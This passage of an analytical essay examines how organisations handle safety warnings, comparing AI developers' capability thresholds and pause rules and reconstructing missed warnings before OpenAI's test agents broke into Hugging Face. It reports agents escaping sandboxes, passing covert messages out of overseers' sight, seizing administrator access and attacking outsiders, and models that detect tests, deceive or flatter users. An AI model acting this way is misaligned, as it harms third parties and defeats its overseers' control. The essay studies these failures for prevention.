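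A formal dissent procedure can oblige managers to listen and answer, but not to agree. It is least useful against a policy set above the last person who can hear an appeal. In July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent a formal dissent to the interim Administrator, Sean Duffy, against what they called "rapid and wasteful changes" dictated by the White House. The aviation magazine *Flying* reports that the administration defended its priorities and dismissed the objections. *Stifling Dissent*, by POGO, a group that monitors the American government, found that some other US agencies give dissenters no right to appeal against the first answer.

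### How to write a tripwire

An escalation path still leaves somebody to judge what a warning means, often in a hurry. A tripwire lets an organisation make that judgement in advance. It has five parts: a measure, a threshold, an owner, an action and a deadline. The warehouse might write:

*If the gas meter beside compressor 3 reads 35 parts per million or more for two minutes, the shift supervisor must switch the compressor off and clear the machine room within ten minutes.*

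By contrast, the rule "Staff should consider a shutdown if gas levels become concerning" has no measure, threshold, owner or deadline. It only requires staff to consider a shutdown, so a supervisor could let gas levels keep rising without breaking it.

Even a complete tripwire can fail if its threshold is too high. The threshold must be far enough below the harmful level to leave time for the action. Suppose a leak doubles the amount of gas in a room every ten minutes, and 300 parts per million is immediately dangerous. A threshold of 35 leaves about 31 minutes before the gas reaches that level. A threshold of 200 leaves about six, which is not enough if clearing the room takes ten. The highest threshold that would work is 150, and it would work only if everyone reacted at once.

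AI developers have a similar problem, because they test their models only at intervals. Anthropic originally tested its models whenever "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set its warning line so that a model at the line would need a further sixfold increase to become dangerous, so a model just under the line at one test should not have become dangerous by the next. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because the science was not mature enough to determine how large the gap should be. That was probably true, but not knowing the right gap is normally a reason to make it larger.

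People can also *game the measure*. In 2008 GM trained some employees in which words and phrases to avoid in writing, according to Aerossurance. A tripwire that depends on how engineers describe a fault fails if they learn to describe faults mildly. Adding a second measure outside their control, such as the number of airbags that failed in crashes, would make the tripwire harder to game. AI models could also game a tripwire. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, so a reassuring result could mean that a model is safe or that it recognised the test.

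Organisations may also *move a limit when they reach it*. NASA's launch constraint on the shuttle's O-rings had a clear action and an owner, but that owner, booster project manager Lawrence Mulloy, kept waiving it.

Anthropic has revised several of its limits. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed a security standard called ASL-3 so that it no longer covered theft of a model by sophisticated employees. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the dangers it had in mind did not depend on such theft. The argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the company was not about to have to meet the original standard.

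In April and July 2026 Anthropic also revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to reach the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of that automation. Under the July version, a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For instance, if AI tools kept progress steady when its speed would otherwise have halved, they would have doubled the pace without crossing the threshold. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has been hard to define. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the revision is a sensible correction or a convenient one.

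Some limits will turn out to be wrong, so an organisation needs a way to change them. It can require approval from someone other than the limit's owner, a published reason, and a wait of some months before a looser limit takes effect. Anthropic does the first two. Its board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, and Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of differences. But a change can take effect on the day it is published.

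Finally, a tripwire cannot detect a danger that nobody foresaw. GM could have set a strict limit on stalls and still missed the problem with the airbags. OpenAI had the same difficulty. It admits in its technical report that its agents' behaviour before the Hugging Face break-in did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident. An organisation can partly cover such cases with a general rule that when staff see something they cannot explain, a named person must investigate it by a set date and decide whether it needs its own tripwire. This rule is vaguer than the one about the gas meter, and people will argue about what counts as unexplained, but it at least makes someone responsible for finding out.

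### Which AI thresholds oblige anyone to act?

The largest AI developers have published their own tripwires, usually called capability thresholds. These describe dangerous things a model might become able to do and how the company will respond.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. OpenAI will not release a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further protection.

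*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework, described the High level for cyberattacks as vague and the Critical level as seemingly "extremely high". But on 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level. By then, other models had already been involved in a real attack on another company, the Hugging Face break-in. Astra played no part in that attack, and OpenAI had not announced a Critical rating for either of the two models that did.

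OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, says the company tightened its monitoring of Astra after making this decision. It had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, though some work on Astra continued under stricter security. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

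It is less clear that the threshold caused the pause. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, the pause must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI made its decision about Astra. The break-in and early evidence about Astra may have been enough to prompt it. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This could lead to stricter rules, since OpenAI says it wants to bring safeguards together across training and release. The rules will be stricter if they require the company to do more about a model like Astra than the old ones did.

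Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a commitment to pause. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

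Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then show that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the second, every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make a strong case that its model is safe. Anthropic must then match its competitors' protection.

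These promises leave out what is probably the most dangerous situation, a close race against a developer with weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but does not promise one. It also admits that it will often not know enough to tell whether either situation applies, which makes the promises hard to enforce.

Even people who dislike the change disagree about it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but prefers that it do so openly rather than break a promise silently. That seems right, because staff and outsiders can plan around a weak promise if they know it is weak. But a company can use the argument about competitors to justify almost anything, and each competitor can make the same argument.

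The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It sets alert thresholds below those levels, which is a sensible way to gain time. A model that reaches an alert threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan, and one that reaches a critical level needs approval from a company governance body before release. But the framework presents its security measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

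| Developer | What sets off the duty | What the company must then do | Who judges whether it has done enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A High capability | Hold back release until it has reduced the risk | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI | A Critical capability | Put safeguards in place during development as well | The same |
| Anthropic | A clear lead with a highly capable model, or competitors that all have strong safeguards | Delay development and release as needed | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |
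| Anthropic | An internal model with significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly | Publish an analysis within 30 days | The same |
| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level | Hold back release until it approves the safety case | A company governance body |

On paper, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a firmer duty than Anthropic to hold back a release, while Anthropic's firmest duties are to explain itself. Besides the 30-day rule, Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors pose anyway. These duties have dates and owners, so it is easier to check whether Anthropic has met them than whether OpenAI has "sufficiently" reduced a risk.

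All three companies can rewrite their own rules, and they largely judge for themselves whether they have made a model safe enough. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they may change it if they publish their reasons. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

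### The protocol OpenAI announced in August 2026

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also introduced rules for how staff should respond when a model is already misbehaving. These rules are closer to the warehouse's gas meter because they operate on a timescale of minutes.

When OpenAI's automatic monitoring picks up worrying behaviour, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as a model crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those paged may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, a rule called a *default to pause*.

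The rule requires a researcher who wants to continue to prove that nothing is wrong, which puts the burden of proof where the Challenger engineers needed it. Someone who is merely unsure after half an hour has an instruction to follow.

OpenAI announced much of the rest as work in progress. The table combines OpenAI's technical report with its 26 August summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

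| Part | Position in late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Notice to staff within 30 minutes | In use, as a goal |
| Round-the-clock page for the most severe alerts | In use |
| Pause if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In use, as an expectation |
| Automatic stop if nobody answers the page | Under construction |
| Severity levels, with a set response for each | Under development |
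| Clear list of teams that must respond | Planned |
| Rules on who may pause work, isolate systems, inform outsiders and approve a restart | Planned |
| Set handling of misbehaviour that employees notice | Planned |

OpenAI required the monitoring for all use of Astra with tools, and for training and tests in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It was still extending the system to other work.

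The finished parts of the rules depend on the unfinished ones. Without an automatic stop, a page that nobody answers may have no effect. The 30-minute rule also applies to "the safety, security and research teams", and three teams can wait for one another just as GM's committees did. The planned rules could solve this by naming the person on each shift who must order the pause, and a deputy. OpenAI has promised to specify which teams must respond, but a list of teams would not make any one person responsible. The right to restart is especially important, because after half an hour of uncertainty the researchers whose experiment was stopped will want to resume it.

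Thirty minutes may also be too long. If staff use all the time available, an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. On 11 July the agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face and, 29 minutes later, were sharing its production credentials with one another. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught earlier behaviour and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have left enough time, but OpenAI improved the monitoring it used in its investigation with hindsight from this incident, and the next one may look different. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown, which would remove the delay but also the chance for a person to notice a false alarm.

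The largest gap concerns warnings from people. The 30-minute rule starts with an automatic alert, but an internal team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised behaviour in late May, weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's planned protocol would ensure that someone sorts and escalates such reports, but in August the company had not published a time limit for them. OpenAI could let an employee's report start the same 30-minute clock. Any employee could then halt an experiment unless somebody quickly proved them wrong, so OpenAI would have to decide how much evidence a report needs before the clock starts.

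## Lost or refused? What happened to warnings at AI developers

A company that loses warnings needs better ways to pass them on, while one that hears them and refuses to act needs different rules about who decides. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened, because they see only the accident and whatever the company chooses to publish. Five recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic left enough evidence to test these explanations. The best documented is the break-in at Hugging Face.

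### Who knew what before the break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. Agents that it had meant to keep offline and apart from one another got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them pass the test.

Since 12 May, the agents had been leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, using it as a message board. OpenAI's technical report says that around 26 May "an internal team" saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not named the team or described what the team did next.

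On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package store to post messages to each other and to get into other parts of the network. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before, but OpenAI's account suggests that nobody discovered this for another eight days.

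Late on 4 July the agents overloaded the store and it stopped working. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and this time the responders found the administrator accounts. They took the store offline, rebuilt it, blocked the route the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But the leaders in charge of the response did not know that the message board existed. "We weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point," Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in an August post quoted by WIRED.

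By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert, about activity inside OpenAI's own network, led OpenAI staff to begin shutting down the tests. The staff connected their agents to the break-in on 20 July, a week after it had ended.

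### Eight days between two groups of responders

The best evidence that OpenAI lost a warning is that on-call staff linked an alert to the message board on 27 June, but on 5 July the leaders handling an incident in the same package store had not heard of it. The warning only had to pass from the people who respond to security alerts to their supervisors, not across a company of thousands. A note in the store's incident history that agents were passing messages through the store might have been enough.

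The leaders had also found a more obvious problem, a software flaw, which they repaired quickly and properly. Barry Turner, the sociologist who studied the Aberfan disaster, would have recognised the flaw as a decoy, a real problem whose solution made people feel they had dealt with the danger. Rebuilding the store also wiped the message board, though OpenAI describes this as a side effect. The responders had kept a copy of the old store, so anyone who knew to look could still find the notes.

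Restarting the tests would have been a harder decision for someone who knew about the board. Closing one hole does little good if hundreds of agents are working together to find the next one, and they found it within a day.

It is less certain that telling the leaders would have prevented the break-in. The on-call staff knew about the board on 27 June and were not alarmed enough to stop the test, so their leaders, given the same facts, might also have let it continue. Telling more people would have helped only if someone had seen why the board mattered.

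### Why the board may have looked harmless

OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons for letting the test continue. One likely reason is that the test used agents whose job was to attack software. Such agents naturally set off alarms about attacks, so the staff may have been used to these alerts.

Suppose the security tool raises an alert in 90% of dangerous tests and 60% of ordinary cybersecurity tests. An alert then multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.5, raising a 1% chance to about 1.5%, so giving it little weight is reasonable. But suppose agents meant to be isolated communicate with each other in 50% of dangerous tests and only 2% of harmless ones. Finding a message board they use to communicate then multiplies the odds by 25, and if this evidence is independent of the alert, the chance of danger rises to about 27%. These invented figures illustrate how people can investigate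 a weak warning, discover a much stronger one and still judge the case by the first.

Escapes from sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models are run, had also become familiar. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* repeats what an anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME magazine: "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them." NASA had come to treat the space shuttle's foam loss in much the same way. The employee added that it is impossible to patch everything a creative AI might do, so at least one person at OpenAI understood the weakness of this approach.

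The volume of data supports the explanation that warnings get lost in noise. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*) that the company often ran several tests at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the output. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July alone. Reading them at one a minute would take a person about 29 working weeks. However, nobody had to read them all to learn that the board existed, and at least two groups at OpenAI knew about it by the end of June.

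### The warning that executives turned down

OpenAI's executives had received a related warning months before the break-in, when two employees emailed them about poor monitoring. The employees said no extra security measures followed, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

The headline's word "ignored" is a little misleading, because the executives replied and gave a reason. They understood the request but put the release date first, so this was a refusal. The refusal may also have made later warnings easier to lose. OpenAI had software that scanned models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on the tests that led to the break-in, so the company depended on a team happening to notice something odd, understanding it and telling the right person.

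This connection is plausible but unproven. The newspaper has seen the emails but has not published them in full, so outsiders do not know whether the two employees asked for this kind of monitoring or how much it would have delayed the release. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

The New York Times also reported that outside researchers had found ways to read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company at first ignored the researchers when they contacted it. Pusateri said OpenAI had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers raised. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's difficulty with unwelcome security reports went beyond model testing.

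There is much less evidence that fear kept the May team quiet. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers four months later, so the dismissals cannot explain anyone's silence in the spring. Colleagues who had heard about the two employees' emails might have concluded that raising the subject again was pointless, but nobody has publicly said so.

### "Could" and "should"

OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter summary on 26 August. It wrote in the report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote in the summary that they "should have".

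The first version says only that an earlier response was possible, which is true of almost any accident. In the second, OpenAI admits a failure and names weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs as a contributing cause. The difference in wording may be unintentional. But when WIRED asked why staff who knew about the board had apparently not told the executives responsible, a spokesperson repeated the "could" version and said that work on the response process was continuing.

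That left WIRED's question unanswered. OpenAI has not said whether the May team told anyone, who received the on-call staff's advice on 27 June, whether the responders on 5 July could see the record of that earlier alert, or who approved the restart on 7 July. WIRED also noticed that OpenAI did not explain why its monitoring took until 5 July to raise an alert about an outage that began on 4 July.

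OpenAI's earlier account makes it even harder to tell what happened to the May observation. Two of its staff described the incident at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Eastland wrote in the Bloomberg article *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* that the agents had communicated through "undetected message boards". Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that a team had seen one in late May. Both accounts can be true if "undetected" referred only to the first notes, or if it was the reporter's word and not the speakers'. But if the speakers believed that nobody had noticed the board, the May observation had still not reached them more than two weeks after OpenAI discovered the incident.

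Outside investigators could not resolve this. Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying in detail how the agents behaved, mostly from 7 July onwards. OpenAI had set the study period as 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers' remit excluded the earlier events in training and OpenAI's own investigation. There is therefore no independent study of what OpenAI's employees knew in May. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit the company with inviting independent researchers but object that it could decide who they were and what they saw.

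### Incidents that nobody had noticed

Anthropic's case differs because no employee is publicly known to have seen a warning and failed to pass it on. After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its testing records and found that its models had also attacked real computer systems. Axios reported that Meta made a similar announcement in the same weeks. Google later disclosed incidents too, and according to The New York Times, all three companies were unaware of the attacks when they happened.

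The companies' own records contained the evidence, but nobody noticed it, so escalation failed at the first step. This fits the explanation that warnings get lost among other signals, and is an extreme case of it. An anonymous reporting channel or a named person to receive warnings would have made no difference, because nobody knew there was anything to report.

Anthropic already knew of the danger in general terms. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers had acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from sandboxes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all supplied models and private information for the report. So the companies knew that their agents sometimes escaped, and they could have searched their old tests for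 attacks on outsiders at any time. Until July, however, they seem to have lacked a specific example to search for and a strong reason to search.

This partly counts in Anthropic's favour, since a company that doesn't look for embarrassing incidents won't find any to announce. But it also shows that a clean record meant little before July. If a company checks 5% of its test records, it has a 95% chance of missing an incident that appears in only one of them. If it does miss the incident, staff will sincerely tell managers that nothing has gone wrong.

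OpenAI also missed incidents that outsiders later found in public traces. In September a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that other experts thought the agents were looking for a way in, though there was no sign they had succeeded. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the events of 13 May, but researchers told Reuters the activity went beyond what OpenAI had described. In another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's employees realised its AI was responsible only after an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, found the evidence.

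Wiedermann-Moeller thinks catching the agents in May could have prevented the July break-in, but that depends on how OpenAI would have responded. A team did catch agents using the internet, which was forbidden, in late May, and the break-in still happened.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automatic checks flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees discussed the account and that some urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

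Nearly every step of the escalation path worked here. The system detected the messages, the people who read them thought them dangerous and said so, and the warning reached leaders who could decide what to do. Neither noise nor silence explains the outcome. The leaders applied OpenAI's rule of contacting the police only about a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and they judged that this case fell short of it.

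OpenAI defended its rule by saying that people tell ChatGPT private things, and that reporting too many users would invade their privacy and could harm people who posed no threat. A police visit can be very distressing for a teenager who was writing a violent story, and for their family.

The argument has force because attacks are so rare. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent messages, and five of the account holders later attack someone. If it reported every account, police would visit 1,999 harmless people for each attacker. But employees do not discuss every banned account at length. Suppose they seriously debate 100, and two of those belong to attackers. If the company reported only those 100, one report in 50 would concern an attacker. These numbers are made up, but a worried discussion among a dozen experienced staff is evidence of danger, and the leaders could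 have given it weight without reporting everybody who writes about guns.

The police might also have known things that OpenAI did not. After the shooting, they said that officers had been to the user's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. Because that information was independent of the chat messages, the two together would have been much more worrying than either alone. OpenAI's leaders had to judge the messages without the police's information, and telling the police was the only way to combine the two.

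The leaders were right that the attack was not imminent in June, since it came almost eight months after they discussed the account. This suggests that the main fault lay in the rule rather than in how they applied it. If a company reports only imminent threats, the police will receive only the warnings that leave them the least time to act.

OpenAI has since changed the rule. In February 2026 it told the Canadian government that it would now refer some cases in which a user had not mentioned a target, a weapon and a time, and that it would have reported this account under the new criteria. That is a clear admission that the old rule was inadequate, but OpenAI made it already knowing about the shooting. Whether the new rule is better also depends on how many harmless people OpenAI reports to the police under it, and a public inquiry into a shooting is unlikely to count them.

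The explanation about obligation fits best of the four. Employees could urge their leaders to act, but nobody had a duty to do more than ban the account when a case fell below the threshold. The leaders may also have dismissed the messages as fantasy, though the reasoning they published was about the threshold.

### When the figures looked good

OpenAI overruled a vaguer warning in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or had a dangerous idea. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

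OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically call it sycophantic, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI chose to rely on these results despite the testers' unease, and released the model.

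The figures from the trial could not show whether the testers were right. Because people enjoy flattery, users would probably have liked the new version whether it was more helpful or merely more flattering. Their approval was therefore very weak evidence against the testers' concern.

Here the warning was explained away, much as it was the night before the Challenger launch, when NASA asked Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern and he couldn't. An organisation that accepts only numbers will overrule its most experienced people when they notice something it cannot yet measure. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let such unquantified judgements block a release even if the other results looked good.

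The original decision is partly defensible, because some testers will always find that a new model feels odd. OpenAI has not published how often testers said this about versions that turned out well. If they complained about half of all releases, their complaint in April 2025 carried little information, but if they complained about only one in twenty, ignoring it was a much worse mistake.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

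In September 2026 OpenAI acted on a warning before any harm occurred, shelving a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to a Reuters report on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

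The company gave up a planned release of a leading model when its competitors were releasing theirs. This is evidence that AI companies sometimes act on warnings even when doing so costs them money.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable to the warning. It came from tests that OpenAI had planned, staff could compare the results with a standard, and somebody had to decide by the release date. Nobody had to recognise a strange pattern in a log, contradict a superior or interrupt work already under way. The May observation had none of these advantages, since staff were not testing for message boards and had no deadline for deciding whether they mattered.

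OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, with politicians, prosecutors and its own employees asking whether it took safety seriously. A year earlier, it might have released the same model. The case is also weak evidence of how companies treat warnings from individuals, because a company may act on its formal tests and still ignore an engineer who notices something they do not cover.

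### The records that would decide it

The table shows where each warning stopped and which explanation best fits the current evidence. It lists three warnings from the Hugging Face incident separately because they seem to have failed in different ways.

| Warning | Where the path broke | Explanation that fits best | Record that would settle the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' emails about monitoring, months before the break-in | Decision: executives put the release date first | Refused, with nobody obliged to act | The full emails, and any estimate of what better monitoring would have cost |
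| Message board seen in late May | Somewhere after noticing | Unknown | The team's messages from that week, and interviews with its members |
| Message board found again on 27 June | Interpretation by on-call staff, then relay to their leaders | Explained away, then lost | The on-call log, with the reasons for continuing and the names of those who received the advice |
| Anthropic's own incidents | Noticing | Lost among other data | A list of alerts from the original tests, showing whether anyone opened them |
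| Tumbler Ridge | Decision | Refused under a rule that required no action | The leaders' written reasons, and what became of similar users whom OpenAI did not report |
| Testers' unease about GPT-4o | Decision | Explained away by favourable figures | The testers' comments on earlier releases, including the successful ones |
| Test results for GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not break | None needed | The release standard as it stood before the tests, alongside the results |

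The late May observation is the most important gap, and each explanation for it would leave a different trace. If the warning got lost, there should be a message or report that nobody with authority opened. If the team explained it away, its notes might describe the board as another example of agents cheating on a test. If a manager received the warning but had no duty to act, they may have sent a friendly reply and done nothing. If team members kept quiet because they were afraid or thought speaking up was useless, there may be no written record, and only interviews could reveal this.

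Counting the recorded cases would be a poor way to decide whether AI companies mostly lose or mostly refuse warnings. The public record probably overrepresents refusals, because a person who was overruled remembers it and can tell a journalist, while a lost warning often leaves nobody like that. But a company writing about its own accident has a reason to describe a refusal as a failure of communication, which sounds less deliberate.

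METR has asked that independent investigators of serious incidents be able to interview staff as well as study the models. Interviews would help most with the May observation, as long as staff felt free to answer. Prosecutors may obtain answers before independent investigators do. WIRED reported in August that the attorneys general of 15 US states had asked OpenAI to preserve evidence about the break-in, and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena for information.

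## Should one doubtful report be enough to stop work?

When OpenAI's on-call staff found the agents' message board on 27 June 2026, they advised that the test did not need to stop. Whether that was bad advice depends partly on what would have been lost by stopping, and on how often such discoveries turn out to be harmless.

Some people think one credible worry should be enough to pause work, because a pause does much less harm than a disaster. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* makes a similar argument about policy, saying that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control over AI a national security priority. Others reply that most worries are unfounded, so an organisation that stops for every one wastes a great deal of work and teaches its staff to ignore warnings.

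### The price of a pause

A pause is worthwhile if

p × H > C

where p is the probability of danger, H is the harm the pause would avoid and C is what the pause costs. In the earlier example, one report raised the probability of danger to 6.6%. If the harm is 50 times the cost, the expected benefit of pausing is 0.066 × 50, or 3.3 times the cost. Pausing pays, although about 14 of every 15 pauses will prove needless. A manager who judges the rule by counting needless pauses will think it is failing.

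With these figures, pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 2%. People who agree on the probability can still disagree about whether to pause if they have different lengths of pause in mind. Two weeks is 672 times as long as half an hour. If the loss from a pause grows in proportion to its length, a report that easily justifies stopping a test for half an hour may be far too weak to justify a two-week halt.

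H is also smaller than the full harm of a disaster, because a pause may not prevent it. OpenAI's two-day halt to its cybersecurity tests in July did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, and nobody in charge used it to find out that the agents were communicating. A pause helps only if someone learns or changes something before work resumes.

### What a false alarm costs later

The simple rule treats each report as if it were the last. If false alarms make people respond less to later warnings, the rule becomes

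p × H > C + (1 − p) × F

where F is the later harm that one false alarm causes. With the same figures as before, pausing stops being worthwhile once F is more than about 2.5 times the cost of a pause.

F could easily be large enough to cancel the benefit of pausing. Suppose each false alarm makes staff one percentage point less likely to respond to a real danger, and they face five real dangers before the effect wears off. F is then 5 × 0.01 × 50, or 2.5 times the cost of a pause, which is enough to cancel the benefit. If they face only one real danger in that time, F is half the cost of a pause and pausing is still clearly worthwhile. An organisation can reduce F by having different people handle doubtful reports and the most serious alarms.

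The best-known evidence on whether needless alarms slow people's responses comes from hospital monitors, which sound when a patient's heart rate or breathing changes. Most alarms need no action, so clinicians worry about *alarm fatigue*. In a 2015 study at an American children's hospital, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work. The more needless alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one.

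The nurses may also have been slower because they were busier, which filming alone cannot rule out. And a nurse who has just checked a patient several times and found nothing wrong has good reason not to hurry. The finding still supports the worry about fatigue where alarms are very frequent, but it is weaker evidence about a workplace where somebody raises a concern once a week.

### Toyota's cord

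Toyota is the usual example of a company that lets anyone stop work. A worker on its assembly line who notices a problem pulls a cord, which lights a sign and calls a team leader. The line keeps moving at first. If the leader and the worker fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, the leader cancels the call and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise, the line stops at that point until they have dealt with the problem.

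So the cord mainly calls for help, and a false alarm usually takes little more than a short walk by the team leader. The worker doesn't have to decide whether a loose part justifies halting a factory. But the cord works well partly because a leader can usually see whether a part fits. The ammonia technician's supervisor could similarly check for a leak with a gas meter, but a researcher may need days to work out why an AI agent is leaving notes in a package store. Toyota's success is also not a controlled test of the cord, since the company differs from its rivals in many other ways.

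### Emergency teams in Australian hospitals

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (2005) reports the MERIT trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as usual. Ward staff could call the team to a patient who met certain criteria, without waiting for the patient's heart to stop. The 12 hospitals spent four months preparing staff, and the researchers then compared all 23 over six months.

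Staff in the hospitals with teams made far more emergency calls. But the trial found no significant difference in its main outcome, which combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

Staff called the team for only a minority of the patients who met the criteria. The trial shows what happens when an organisation lets staff call but many still don't. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if somebody answered every warning, so it doesn't establish that responding to more warnings achieves little.

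The hospitals also differed so much that the trial could have missed a real benefit. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009) lists each hospital's rate for the main outcome, which ranged from 0.6 to 19.8 events per 1,000 admissions before the teams started. The rate later fell in six of the twelve hospitals with teams and eight of the eleven without them. However, the two largest falls, from 15.4 to 5.9 and from 19.8 to 12.4, were in the two hospitals with the highest starting rates, and both had teams.

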